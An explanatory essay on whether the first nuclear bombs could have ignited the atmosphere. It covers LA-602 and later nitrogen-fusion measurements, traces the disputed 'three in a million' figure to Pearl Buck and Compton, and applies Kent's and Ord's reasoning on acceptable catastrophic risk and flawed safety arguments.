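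The losses grow as the reaction spreads. Konopinski and his colleagues pictured a thickening shell of burning air that eventually behaves like a flat wave, and they found that the inverse Compton effect would put it out within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. This is why they call a chain reaction "impossible" in the paper's abstract. The effect would not stop a reaction inside the 7-metre sphere, where most of the X-rays would escape without a collision, but a reaction that spread further would soon become large enough for the effect to matter.

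### Exaggerating the danger

Konopinski and his colleagues were unsure about several of the processes, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". The cross section of 2 barns and the energy release of 17.7 MeV per reaction both come from this policy. They also assumed that all the fusion energy went first into heating the nuclei, and they left out several effects that would have reduced the share of the bomb's energy available to heat the air.

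The air's expansion would also have hindered the reaction, because the heated sphere would start to blow apart and cool before most of its nitrogen had reacted. At 10 MeV, a nitrogen nucleus crosses 57 metres in about four millionths of a second, less time than it would take to fuse even in the worst case.

The physicists could reach a firm conclusion without knowing the cross section because they exaggerated the danger. This method works only for uncertainties that people have noticed, so it cannot account for dangers they have not thought of or mistakes they do not know they have made.

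LA-602 analyses a hot region spreading outwards as a plain front, and it could not rule out every other pattern. Its last paragraphs state that there was still a remote chance that some "less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going in the atmosphere.

LA-602 also points out that even if a reaction stopped after a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. The nitrogen in a sphere of air 300 metres in radius could release about 1.5 million megatons if all of it fused, and 15,000 megatons if only 1 percent did.

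LA-602 ends by concluding that it would be unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and still less reasonable to expect it to spread without limit. But it calls further work highly desirable, because the argument is complicated and lacks "satisfactory experimental foundations". It also recommends measuring the nitrogen cross section in its discussion of the safety factor. The ending is more cautious than the abstract, but the two are compatible, because "impossible" in the abstract applies to the process the paper calculates, while the closing doubts concern processes it does not calculate and numbers that nobody had measured.

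### The nitrogen experiments at Oak Ridge

Physicists took up the measurement about five years later, when the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman announced the decision to build it on 31 January 1950. That August Alexander Zucker, a physicist who had just finished his doctorate, arrived at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Most details of his experiment come from an undated history by Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where he did the work.

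Measuring nitrogen fusion means firing nitrogen nuclei at other nitrogen nuclei, which was difficult in 1950. If the target is at rest, half the beam's energy goes into moving the colliding pair forward, so the beam needs about 17 MeV to overcome a barrier of 8 or 9 MeV. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles as they spiral outwards in a magnetic field, and the energy a particle gains rises as the square of its charge. A nitrogen atom that has lost three electrons therefore comes out with nine times the energy of one that has lost one.

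Zucker's first task was to build a source of this triply charged nitrogen, and he and Royce Jones had one running by November 1950. He started on the cyclotron in the spring of 1951. Y-12 still had the huge magnets it had used to separate uranium during the war, and a cyclotron 22 inches across already sat in a gap in one of them. Zucker based his 63-inch machine on its design. At the same field strength, the extra width alone would give a particle about eight times as much energy.

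The team took about nine months to design, build and install the new cyclotron. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and concluded that it was too small for the atmosphere to ignite. Wiescher and Langanke also report that the measured cross section was smaller than the geometric one in LA-602. In his conference paper, Wiescher says Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate of the fusion rate, which is true only in the sense that the estimate was a safe upper limit.

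Accounts differ on what Zucker knew. In Y-12's history, his superiors asked him to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker said that, for security reasons, nobody had directly told him or the other experimenters why the data were of interest. He may have worked out the purpose for himself, or learned it later.

It's also not certain that the result came before the first full-scale hydrogen-bomb test, code-named Mike, which the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952. Nine months from the spring of 1951 is about the start of 1952, and Wiescher says that the cyclotron started operating that year. Zucker and Reynolds therefore had up to ten months to make the measurement before Mike. They probably did, but neither account dates the result.

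Y-12's history overstates the experiment's importance by calling it a "historic and pivotal decision" about whether the hydrogen bomb was safe to use. Truman had ordered the bomb before Zucker reached Oak Ridge, and nothing in either account shows that the people planning Mike were waiting for his answer. The experiment is better evidence that officials still thought the question was worth the cost of a new machine.

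Mike was about 500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the Tsar Bomba about 2,500 times. Neither set off a reaction in the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke take the Tsar Bomba explosion as experimental proof that even the largest bombs had not created the conditions for ignition. The explosion is direct evidence about bombs of that size and design, but it did not test the safety factor at 10 MeV, because the air never came close to that temperature.

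### Later measurements of nitrogen fusion

In the 1970s physicists studied nitrogen fusion again, in more detail and in the open literature. Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976), in *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N*, covered collision energies from the top of the barrier down to about 4.6 MeV. They detected gamma rays from the newly fused nuclei and used a statistical model to calculate how many fusions had occurred. When they tested the method on carbon and oxygen, their results agreed well with those other groups had published.

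At energies below the barrier, the most worrying possibility was a resonance, a narrow range of energies in which nuclei react much more readily than usual. A strong resonance could have made nitrogen fuse faster in cooler air than Gamow's formula predicts. Switkowski and his colleagues found signs of resonances in collisions between carbon and oxygen, but none in collisions between nitrogen nuclei. A simple model of tunnelling through the barrier reproduced their nitrogen results.

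This supports the more realistic version of the calculation in LA-602, in which fusion falls off steeply below the barrier. The measurements do not reach down to the energies that matter in a real fireball, where, according to Wiescher and Langanke, the nuclei that fuse have only a few hundred thousand electronvolts. Physicists still have to extrapolate to those energies, but they can now start from a measured curve. The extreme version does not need the extrapolation, because it assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they touch, even at the lowest energies.

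The safety factor of 1.6 depends on collisions above the barrier. DeYoung and Kolata (1982), in *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14*, measured the cross section for these collisions from 7 to 25 MeV in steps of about a quarter of an MeV. It levelled off at a lower value than they expected from earlier work on similar nuclei, and stayed within 1 or 2 percent of a smooth curve. It probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the value Konopinski and his colleagues assumed. Halving the cross section halves the gain, so the smallest safety factor rises from about 1.6 to about 3.2.

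DeYoung and Kolata also identified eleven different nuclei among the products. Nitrogen fusion therefore doesn't always take the route that yields 17.7 MeV, and the true average energy per fusion is lower than the figure in LA-602, which raises the safety factor further. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated two inputs because they were unsure of them, and later work shows that both were overestimates.

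### Weaver and Wood's proof

Better measurements of nitrogen could not remove the doubt about a "less simple" mode of burning. After a public dispute about the danger, Weaver and Wood (1979), two physicists at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, took up this more general problem in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They worked out the conditions any atmosphere or ocean must meet for a nuclear reaction to travel through it indefinitely, rather than calculating the effects of a particular bomb on the air around it. They then checked whether the Earth's air and sea met those conditions.

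This approach is stronger because a reaction that fails a necessary condition cannot spread, whatever its details. They analysed flat waves passing through a layer of gas or liquid. This shape favours the reaction, because a growing sphere spreads its energy over an ever larger surface. They divided the waves into two kinds, those in which the hot matter and the radiation have similar temperatures and those in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation. LA-602 had covered the first kind in a single sentence.

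Weaver and Wood also calculated how much chain reactions could contribute. In a fusion chain reaction, a fast particle from one fusion strikes another nucleus and makes it react before the particle slows down, so the reaction does not depend entirely on the temperature of the gas. Konopinski and his colleagues had dismissed this possibility for the particles from nitrogen fusion, based on a few measured cross sections. Weaver and Wood included such chains in the general conditions, which covers one of the obvious candidates for a less simple mode of burning.

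Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances". Both men worked at a weapons laboratory and Wood was a protégé of Teller, so they were not complete outsiders. But they published in an open journal, *Physical Review A*, where physicists with no connection to weapons could check the argument. LA-602, by contrast, had stayed secret until the 1970s.

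Weaver and Wood also calculated what it would take for an ocean to detonate. The fuel would be deuterium, which fuses far more easily than nitrogen or oxygen. About one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium. The proportion would have to be about twenty times as high, or one in 300, and even then starting the reaction would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. The asteroid that struck Mexico at the end of the age of the dinosaurs probably released several times that much energy, so explosions that large can occur, but the oceans do not contain enough deuterium to keep the reaction going.

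## Where does the figure of three in a million come from?

Many popular accounts of Trinity say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The number first appeared in 1959, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck called "The bomb – the end of the world?". She wrote it for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after talking to Arthur Compton about the war.

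### Buck's article and Compton's memoir

The figure appears near the end of the article, in two sentences that Inside Science reprints. In the first, Buck reports that Compton said he would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown the chance of vaporising the Earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". She then adds, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

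Buck claims both that Compton had a threshold above which he would have stopped and that somebody calculated the risk and found it just below that threshold. She attributes the threshold to Compton but paraphrases it, although she puts much of his story in quotation marks. She states the result in her own voice, without saying who did the calculation or when.

Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and the speeches Buck gives him follow the memoir almost word for word. The memoir contains no number for the probability of ignition. Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that a bomb could not explode the air or the sea.

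Read literally, the rule in the memoir is stricter, because it requires a finding that ignition could not happen. But Compton may have meant the same thing both times. If Buck asked him how certain the finding had to be, he could have answered with a very small number. He may also not have thought of the number until 1959, seventeen years after he and Oppenheimer talked by the lake.

### The missing calculation

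The physicist Kent examined the figure in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), while studying the safety of particle colliders. He found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. He pointed out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no results from which anyone could derive one.

Turning the safety factor in LA-602 into a probability requires judging how likely the true values were to be worse than those the report assumed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't do this, and they also gave no number for their closing doubt about a "less simple" mode of burning. Kent quotes them as calling such burning a "distant probability", while the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy has "distant possibility".

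The limit Compton chose was probably the only number there ever was. Someone might have made a separate estimate that has since been lost, but the only hint of one is Hamming's story about checking "the probability" of ignition, and he gave no figure. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if an independent calculation had come out just under Compton's limit.

A small change of wording could have produced the second claim. If Compton told Buck that the chance was less than three in a million, he was giving an upper bound, which would hold even if the true chance was zero. Buck would then have turned the bound into an estimate by writing "slightly less". This is a guess, but it would explain why a careful physicist was credited with a calculation that nobody can find.

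### Dudley revives the figure

Buck's article caused no controversy in 1959, according to Kent. The argument began in November 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and he cited Buck's figure. According to Nuclear Secrecy, he mainly asked for someone to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer.

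Lawrence Livermore Laboratory did so within weeks. Its director described the results to the government's energy research agency in a letter of 23 December, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff assumed that, in collisions energetic enough to overcome the electrical barrier, nitrogen fused five times as readily as the geometric cross section allows. They then simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy.

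For the sea, they assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium and an explosion of 500 megatons. Most of the fusion stopped almost at once, and what continued added only 0.006 percent. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the air or the sea to sustain such a reaction. Like LA-602, his letter gives no probability.

Bethe replied to Dudley in the *Bulletin* in 1976. He quoted Dudley's phrase, "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million", and answered that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Dudley's phrase treated the figure as the result of a calculation and no longer as a threshold. Bethe also wrote, as Horgan notes, that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

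Dudley accepted some of the criticisms but raised new possibilities, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the ocean. The magazine's editor then closed the debate, joking that a further reply from Bethe might start "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain". He also pointed out that ordinary hydrogen needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun to fuse.

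The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, and *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) repeats the mistake. Such a mistake is easy to miss because there is no original calculation to check it against.

### Ellsberg and the scientists' doubts

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, discussed the risk of atmospheric ignition in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). According to a reader's comment on Nuclear Secrecy, he argued that the theorists got the odds down to three in a million, but the experimenters knew that an error or omission in the calculations could make the real odds much higher. The evidence doesn't support treating Buck's number as a wartime result, but the point about errors doesn't depend on the number.

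Ellsberg had better evidence for the second half. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (Future and Cosmos, 2018) quotes several passages from his book. In one, Hawkins, the official historian of Los Alamos, tells Ellsberg that before the first explosions the theorists never confirmed that the chance of ignition was zero. Ellsberg also writes that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible.

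Hawkins's remark is compatible with the net loss of energy he reported in his own history, because a calculation can favour safety by a comfortable margin without proving that the chance of disaster is zero. But that kind of proof is missing for almost any prediction about an experiment nobody has tried, so its absence is no reason to prefer three in a million to one in a billion.

According to one of Ellsberg's sources, Fermi said before the test that ignition would be a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at "about ten percent". Taken literally, this is more than 30,000 times Buck's figure. Fermi was joking about the end of the world at the time, so the remark is poor evidence of what he believed. But he could have joked about the danger and still thought "impossible" was too strong a word.

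Wellerstein takes a position between Bethe and Ellsberg in a comment that Horgan prints. He suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much effort and worry it had caused in 1945. He doesn't accept Ellsberg's whole argument, but thinks Ellsberg shows that the scientists of the time could not dismiss the idea as nonsense so easily.

### Did Compton say it?

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe, then 93, where the number came from. Bethe, who replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried, considered the analysis in LA-602 definitive. He said it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities because no plausible explosion could create the conditions needed for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

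In 1976 Bethe had written that Buck misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he blamed Compton for inventing the number. Both explanations were guesses, because Bethe had not been at the interview. His view that no calculation was behind the figure is more credible, because he knew the work on ignition.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, though he could easily have done so and had good reason to defend himself against the charge of gambling with humanity. Kent infers that Compton believed a three-in-a-million risk was about the most the war could justify. AI Impacts finds this persuasive, and adds that Compton lived until 1962 and was still giving lectures in the month before he died.

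Compton's silence is weaker evidence than they suggest. The article caused no controversy, so he may have felt no need to correct it. Bethe didn't publicly accuse Buck of a misunderstanding until 14 years after Compton's death. And if Compton did give Buck the number, that shows what he thought in 1959, and he may have had a different limit in mind in 1942.

Still, the threshold is the more credible of Buck's two claims. She attributes it directly to Compton, it fits the attitude he expressed in his memoir, and he needed no calculation to choose it. None of these reasons supports her other claim, that the risk came out slightly lower.

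### Physical chance and credence

Bethe and his critics were partly answering different questions. One is whether a bomb can ignite the air. The answer depends on the properties of nitrogen and the size of the bomb, and was the same in 1942 as it is today. If the air cannot ignite, even a million Trinity tests would not have ignited it. This is what Bethe meant when he said that ignition was not a matter of probabilities.

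The other question is how confident someone could justifiably be in July 1945, given the evidence. This is a question of credence, so the answer can change while the physics stays the same. For example, a long multiplication has only one correct answer, but someone who has worked it out once by hand should allow for a mistake. Checking the work can change how much they should trust their result.

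Teller's remark to Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test makes sense only as a statement about credence. The physicists had learned more since July, but the air had not become any harder to ignite. In 1951, before the first full-scale hydrogen-bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to rework the problem from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better approaches and reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected any danger, but thinks the request shows that Teller considered the answer worth checking.

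Bethe's own early statements are consistent with this kind of doubt. Soon after the war, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea. Whether ignition is possible is a question of physics, so "extremely unlikely" describes his credence that it is possible at all.

Bethe separated the two again in his *Bulletin* article of March 1946. He argued that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees. Even at 20 million degrees, his figure for the centre of an ordinary star, he put the energy lost as radiation at no less than 10²⁶ times the energy released by the most probable reactions (Bethe, 1946). This ratio is far larger than the 1.6 in LA-602 because it applies to much cooler material, and it isn't a probability either.

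Bethe concluded that the bombs of the time were safe "by enormous margins". But he acknowledged that some scientists might argue for a "remote chance of our concepts of theoretical physics being false at some point". He didn't estimate that chance, and he thought the danger of nuclear war was immeasurably greater.

"Simply impossible" is therefore a good answer to Dudley's claim that a real bomb might ignite the real atmosphere, but an incomplete answer to Ellsberg's question about what the scientists had a right to believe before the test. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity, but that doesn't show that the evidence justified complete certainty or that his colleagues shared it. Even Bethe's comment to Kent that the figure was "far, far too large" is hard to express without probabilities, because it implies that some smaller figure would be closer.

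The distinction doesn't justify treating three in a million as a measure of credence. A physicist in 1945 could reasonably have had a small doubt about the calculation, but nobody is known to have worked out how large it should be. It might have been well above or well below three in a million, depending on whether the physicist feared an undiscovered mistake or had checked the argument in several ways.

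### How the figure can be used

Writers can fairly cite three in a million as the risk above which, according to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project. AI Impacts mostly uses the figure this way, calling it the only documented attempt on the project to set an acceptable limit and citing Bethe's denial alongside it. Used this way, the figure helps show how much risk a senior scientist thought the war could justify, though not whether he was right.

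It's a mistake to say that the Manhattan Project calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, or that LA-602 found one. There is also no evidence that Groves or Oppenheimer adopted the number as a limit. Buck's sentence is about whether Compton would "proceed with the project", and the decision he described to her dates from the summer of 1942, three years before there was a bomb to test. Horgan instead writes that Compton approved the Trinity test based on the odds.

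## How small should the risk have been, and how sure could they be?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if someone can show that the real risk is below it. Compton gave a limit of three in a million, but nobody on the project is known to have estimated the risk, and any estimate could have been wrong. A limit can also be so strict that no argument could be reliable enough to show that the risk is below it.

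### The expected number of deaths

Risk analysts often compare small chances of large disasters by their expected deaths, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so AI Impacts put Compton's limit of three in a million at about 7,000 expected deaths. That figure is an average of two possible outcomes, a three-in-a-million chance that everybody would die and a far larger chance that nobody would.

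Kent argues that a risk of this kind is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. He assumes that people are normally averse to risk, so they prefer the average outcome for certain to a gamble, and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Anyone who accepts both principles has to treat a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world as no better than knowingly killing 7,000 people. The fraction sounds milder because, as AI Impacts point out, it is close to a skydiver's chance of dying on a single jump, although a skydiver chooses the risk and endangers only one life.

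Counting only the people alive in 1945 leaves out everyone born since. Kent roughly estimates 10¹⁷ lives by assuming that about ten billion people will be alive at any time for the Earth's remaining billion years, each living for 100 years. AI Impacts cite an analysis with estimates ranging from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴ future people. The table applies Compton's limit to each figure.

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected loss at three in a million |
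|---|---|---|
| People alive in 1945 | 2.3 billion | 7,000 |
| Future people, low estimate | 10¹³ | 30 million |
| Future people, Kent's estimate | 10¹⁷ | 300 billion |
| Future people, high estimate | 10⁵⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ |

The method stops being much help with the highest estimate, because even a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance would mean 10,000 expected deaths, and nobody could show that any experiment was that safe.

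People also disagree about whether to count future lives at all. Kent counts them fully but admits that it is hard to say who suffers the loss if they never exist. He suggests comparing a disaster that kills everybody with one that kills almost everybody but leaves the planet habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so someone who thinks the first disaster is far worse must value future generations highly. Kent expects that anyone who doesn't think it is far worse will reject this part of his argument.

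### Kent's limits

Kent wanted a limit consistent with the standards governments already apply to other dangers, so he used British rules on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year in all cases, and required operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. A typical accident of this kind would kill fewer than ten people, and Kent used five as a round figure. He read the rules as allowing at most a 1 in a million risk each year of killing about five people, which is five millionths of an expected death a year.

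About six billion people were alive when Kent wrote. Dividing five millionths by that number gives the annual chance of killing everyone that has the same number of expected deaths, about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. He rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. He thinks the limit should be well below this, because risk-averse people would consider one disaster that kills everybody worse than a billion accidents that kill a few people each.

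Counting future lives makes the loss about ten million times larger, which lowers the limit by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. Kent points out that the waste rules also give future people at least as much protection as the living. But those rules protect people who will exist from harm, and we would need a further argument to show that people who never exist have lost something.

Compton's limit is three billion times as high as the laxer of Kent's two figures, although Kent's is per year and Compton's was for a whole project. Part of the gap comes from Kent's starting point, the rules for nuclear waste, which governments hold to a much stricter standard than roads. Someone who started from road deaths would reach a higher limit, though still a low one. In 1945, limiting the risk to one expected death would have required a chance below 1 in 2.3 billion, about 7,000 times stricter than Compton's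 limit.

Some officials at particle-physics laboratories have proposed a different standard, under which people may create a risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts that risk between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. He is not persuaded by the standard, because the existence of a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Compton's limit would fail this test too, since it equals at least 300 years of asteroid risk.

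### What the war could justify

The more serious objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits of taking the risk. Kent partly accepts this, saying that benefits can never make a risk negligible but can justify one that isn't. The benefits in 1942 were much greater than those of a physics experiment. Delaying an experiment postpones some knowledge, but the Americans feared that delaying the bomb would let Hitler get one first. AI Impacts thinks a three-in-a-million risk may have been reasonable for this reason.

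Some invented numbers illustrate how large a risk the reply could justify. Suppose that giving up the bomb in 1942 would have raised the chance of a German victory by one percentage point, and that such a victory would have killed 100 million people. Giving up the bomb would then have meant a million expected deaths. If only the people then alive counted, continuing the project would have been the better choice up to an extinction risk of 1 in 2,300, which is nearly 150 times Compton's limit.

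If extinction would also prevent Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 in 100 billion, about 300,000 times below Compton's limit. A German victory might also have harmed people for generations, which would raise the acceptable risk again. Either way, the war could justify far more risk than Kent's waste rules allow. Whether it could justify Compton's three in a million depends mostly on how much weight we give future people.

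Ord adds another reason for going ahead. If Teller's fear had been right, a secret German bomb programme could have set off the same disaster, so an American decision to stop would have removed only part of the danger.

Compton's own words fit this reasoning badly. AI Impacts quote his remark about "the slavery of the Nazis" to show how high he thought the stakes were, but in it he says he would accept defeat rather than run a chance of extinction. The remark is consistent with his limit of three in a million only if he thought a smaller risk was too small to count as a chance.

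Kent also notes that Compton stated his limit as an actual risk, not as an upper bound. Kent judges a bound by asking whether one would still go ahead if the true risk were exactly that high. Nobody can apply this test to LA-602, because the report gives no probability.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Suppose Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had given a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not take such a number at face value, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then the total risk is

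P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(not A) is the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound. A safety report gives only P(X|A).

Ord and colleagues work through an example in which a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader also puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

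When a report says that a catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero and all the remaining risk comes from the chance that its argument is flawed. Bethe's "simply impossible" is such a claim. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a disaster. However good the physics, the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than that.

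Using the formula requires a rough estimate of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and colleagues collected evidence, most of it from medicine. One analysis of a large biomedical database found that journals retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff give the wrong dose about 1 or 2 percent of the time. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

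These numbers are only a loose guide to how likely a few physicists working on one problem were to make an error, and Ord and colleagues admit that errors may be less common in the hard sciences. But rough numbers may be all that anyone has, and people who cannot avoid a decision have to use the best judgement available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, notes that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

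A safety argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its theory. Long calculations are risky even when each step is easy. A calculation with 30 steps and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. If Hamming's story is true, someone at Los Alamos worried about calculation errors in 1945.

A model fails when it leaves out something that matters. The model in LA-602 would have failed for this reason if air could burn in some "less simple" way.

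Theories fail less often, but nobody can foresee the failure. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, and his answer was about a hundred times too low. Nuclear physics was young in 1942, and physicists had known of the neutron for only ten years. But the ignition argument rested mainly on electrical repulsion and on radiation from electrons, which physicists understood much better than the forces inside the nucleus.

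The next table applies the formula to atmospheric ignition, taking P(X|A) as zero. The chances in the first two columns are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance the argument is unsound | Chance of ignition if it is unsound | Total risk | Expected deaths in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 230 |
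| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million billion | 0.000002 |

Compton's limit lies between the first two rows, so the project could have met or missed it under reasonable assumptions. To reach Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, as in the last row, somebody would have to be a trillion to one sure that the air was safe even if the safety argument was wrong, and they would need a separate argument to justify that confidence.

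### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious mistake of this general kind nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. The bomb released 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and Ord later gave it as 5. It is still the most powerful bomb the United States has exploded. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

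The usual explanation, which Ord gives in both works, concerns the bomb's fuel, which contained both stable forms of lithium. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 can produce tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. In this account, the designers counted on the lithium-6 and assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but the lithium-7 supplied more energy.

Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick, now call this explanation false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), they report that the laboratory's modern computer codes show only a small contribution from lithium-7. They asked colleagues at Livermore to check, and Livermore's own codes gave similar results. The paper doesn't print the calculations, but agreement between two laboratories using separate codes is better evidence than a story that spread through memoirs and popular histories.

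The story probably lasted because it is partly true that the designers understood lithium-7 poorly. In a paper published on the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist put the cross section for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 at 50 thousandths of a barn. By July the laboratory's figure for tritium production was 325 thousandths, close to the modern value. But the error seems to have made little difference to the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the real fault lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. They think the full reason may never be known.

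Ord compares this failure with the ignition calculation. Los Alamos had spent much longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion by then, yet still got it badly wrong. He thinks the world should have demanded less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, and doubts that the physicists could have met that standard. The new findings about lithium don't weaken his argument much, because the prediction was still wrong by a factor of two or three. If anything, they make the error more worrying, because they show that experts misdiagnosed it for seventy years.

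But a yield prediction and a safety argument can fail in different ways. The designers of Bravo were trying to get the yield right, so a large error in either direction was a failure. Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to stay on the safe side, so their conclusion would fail only if they erred in the dangerous direction by more than their margin.

Trinity was about 1.5 million times too weak to heat enough air, so an error as large as Bravo's would not have mattered to that margin. Even a bomb four times as powerful would have been nearly 400,000 times too weak. The safety factor of 1.6 is much closer to the size of the Bravo error. If the true radiation loss had been half what the three physicists calculated, the factor would have fallen to 0.8, and they could no longer have proved that air at 10 MeV always cools.

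Bravo also can't show how often such errors happen, because it is famous for having gone wrong. A fair estimate would have to include all the yields that Los Alamos predicted correctly.

### Does this reasoning forbid everything?

Someone could use the formula to object to almost any activity, since no safety argument is certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this objection to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger makes an absurd threat so large that even a tiny chance that it's true seems reason enough to obey. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

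The fear of atmospheric ignition was different because it came with a plausible mechanism. Before the physicists did their calculations, they had a reason to think that detonating the bomb might ignite the air, but no similar reason to think that cancelling it might.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion or at zero, doubt about its argument nearly always pushes the estimate up, because the true risk can be little or no lower. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported, but only for middling probabilities.

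They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk reported in their example would still rise to about one in ten million. Almost all of that figure comes from the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right.

### How many mistakes would it have taken?

The formula includes the chance of ignition if the safety argument fails, but LA-602 has two main arguments, one about the air's energy balance and one about how little air a bomb can heat. A single mistake would probably not have invalidated both.

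Even if the radiation loss had been half the calculated value, Trinity would still have been far too weak to heat the air. Even if a bomb had heated the air a million times more effectively than expected, the air would still have lost energy faster than it gained it. The physicists' worst-case inputs would also have offset some errors. With the lower nitrogen cross section that later experiments found, the safety factor would have stayed at about 1.6 even with half the radiation loss.

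Ord and colleagues warn that conservative inputs alone are not enough. They put more trust in separate arguments for the same conclusion, because one can hold if another fails. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. The second argument adds nothing if a single mistake would ruin both.

The arguments in LA-602 fall between these cases. They use different physics, but the same three men wrote them and assumed the same simple pattern of spreading in both. The men might therefore have overlooked a more complicated mode of burning. Bethe's earlier calculation was only a partial check, because he and Konopinski belonged to the same small group and knew what answer their colleagues hoped for.

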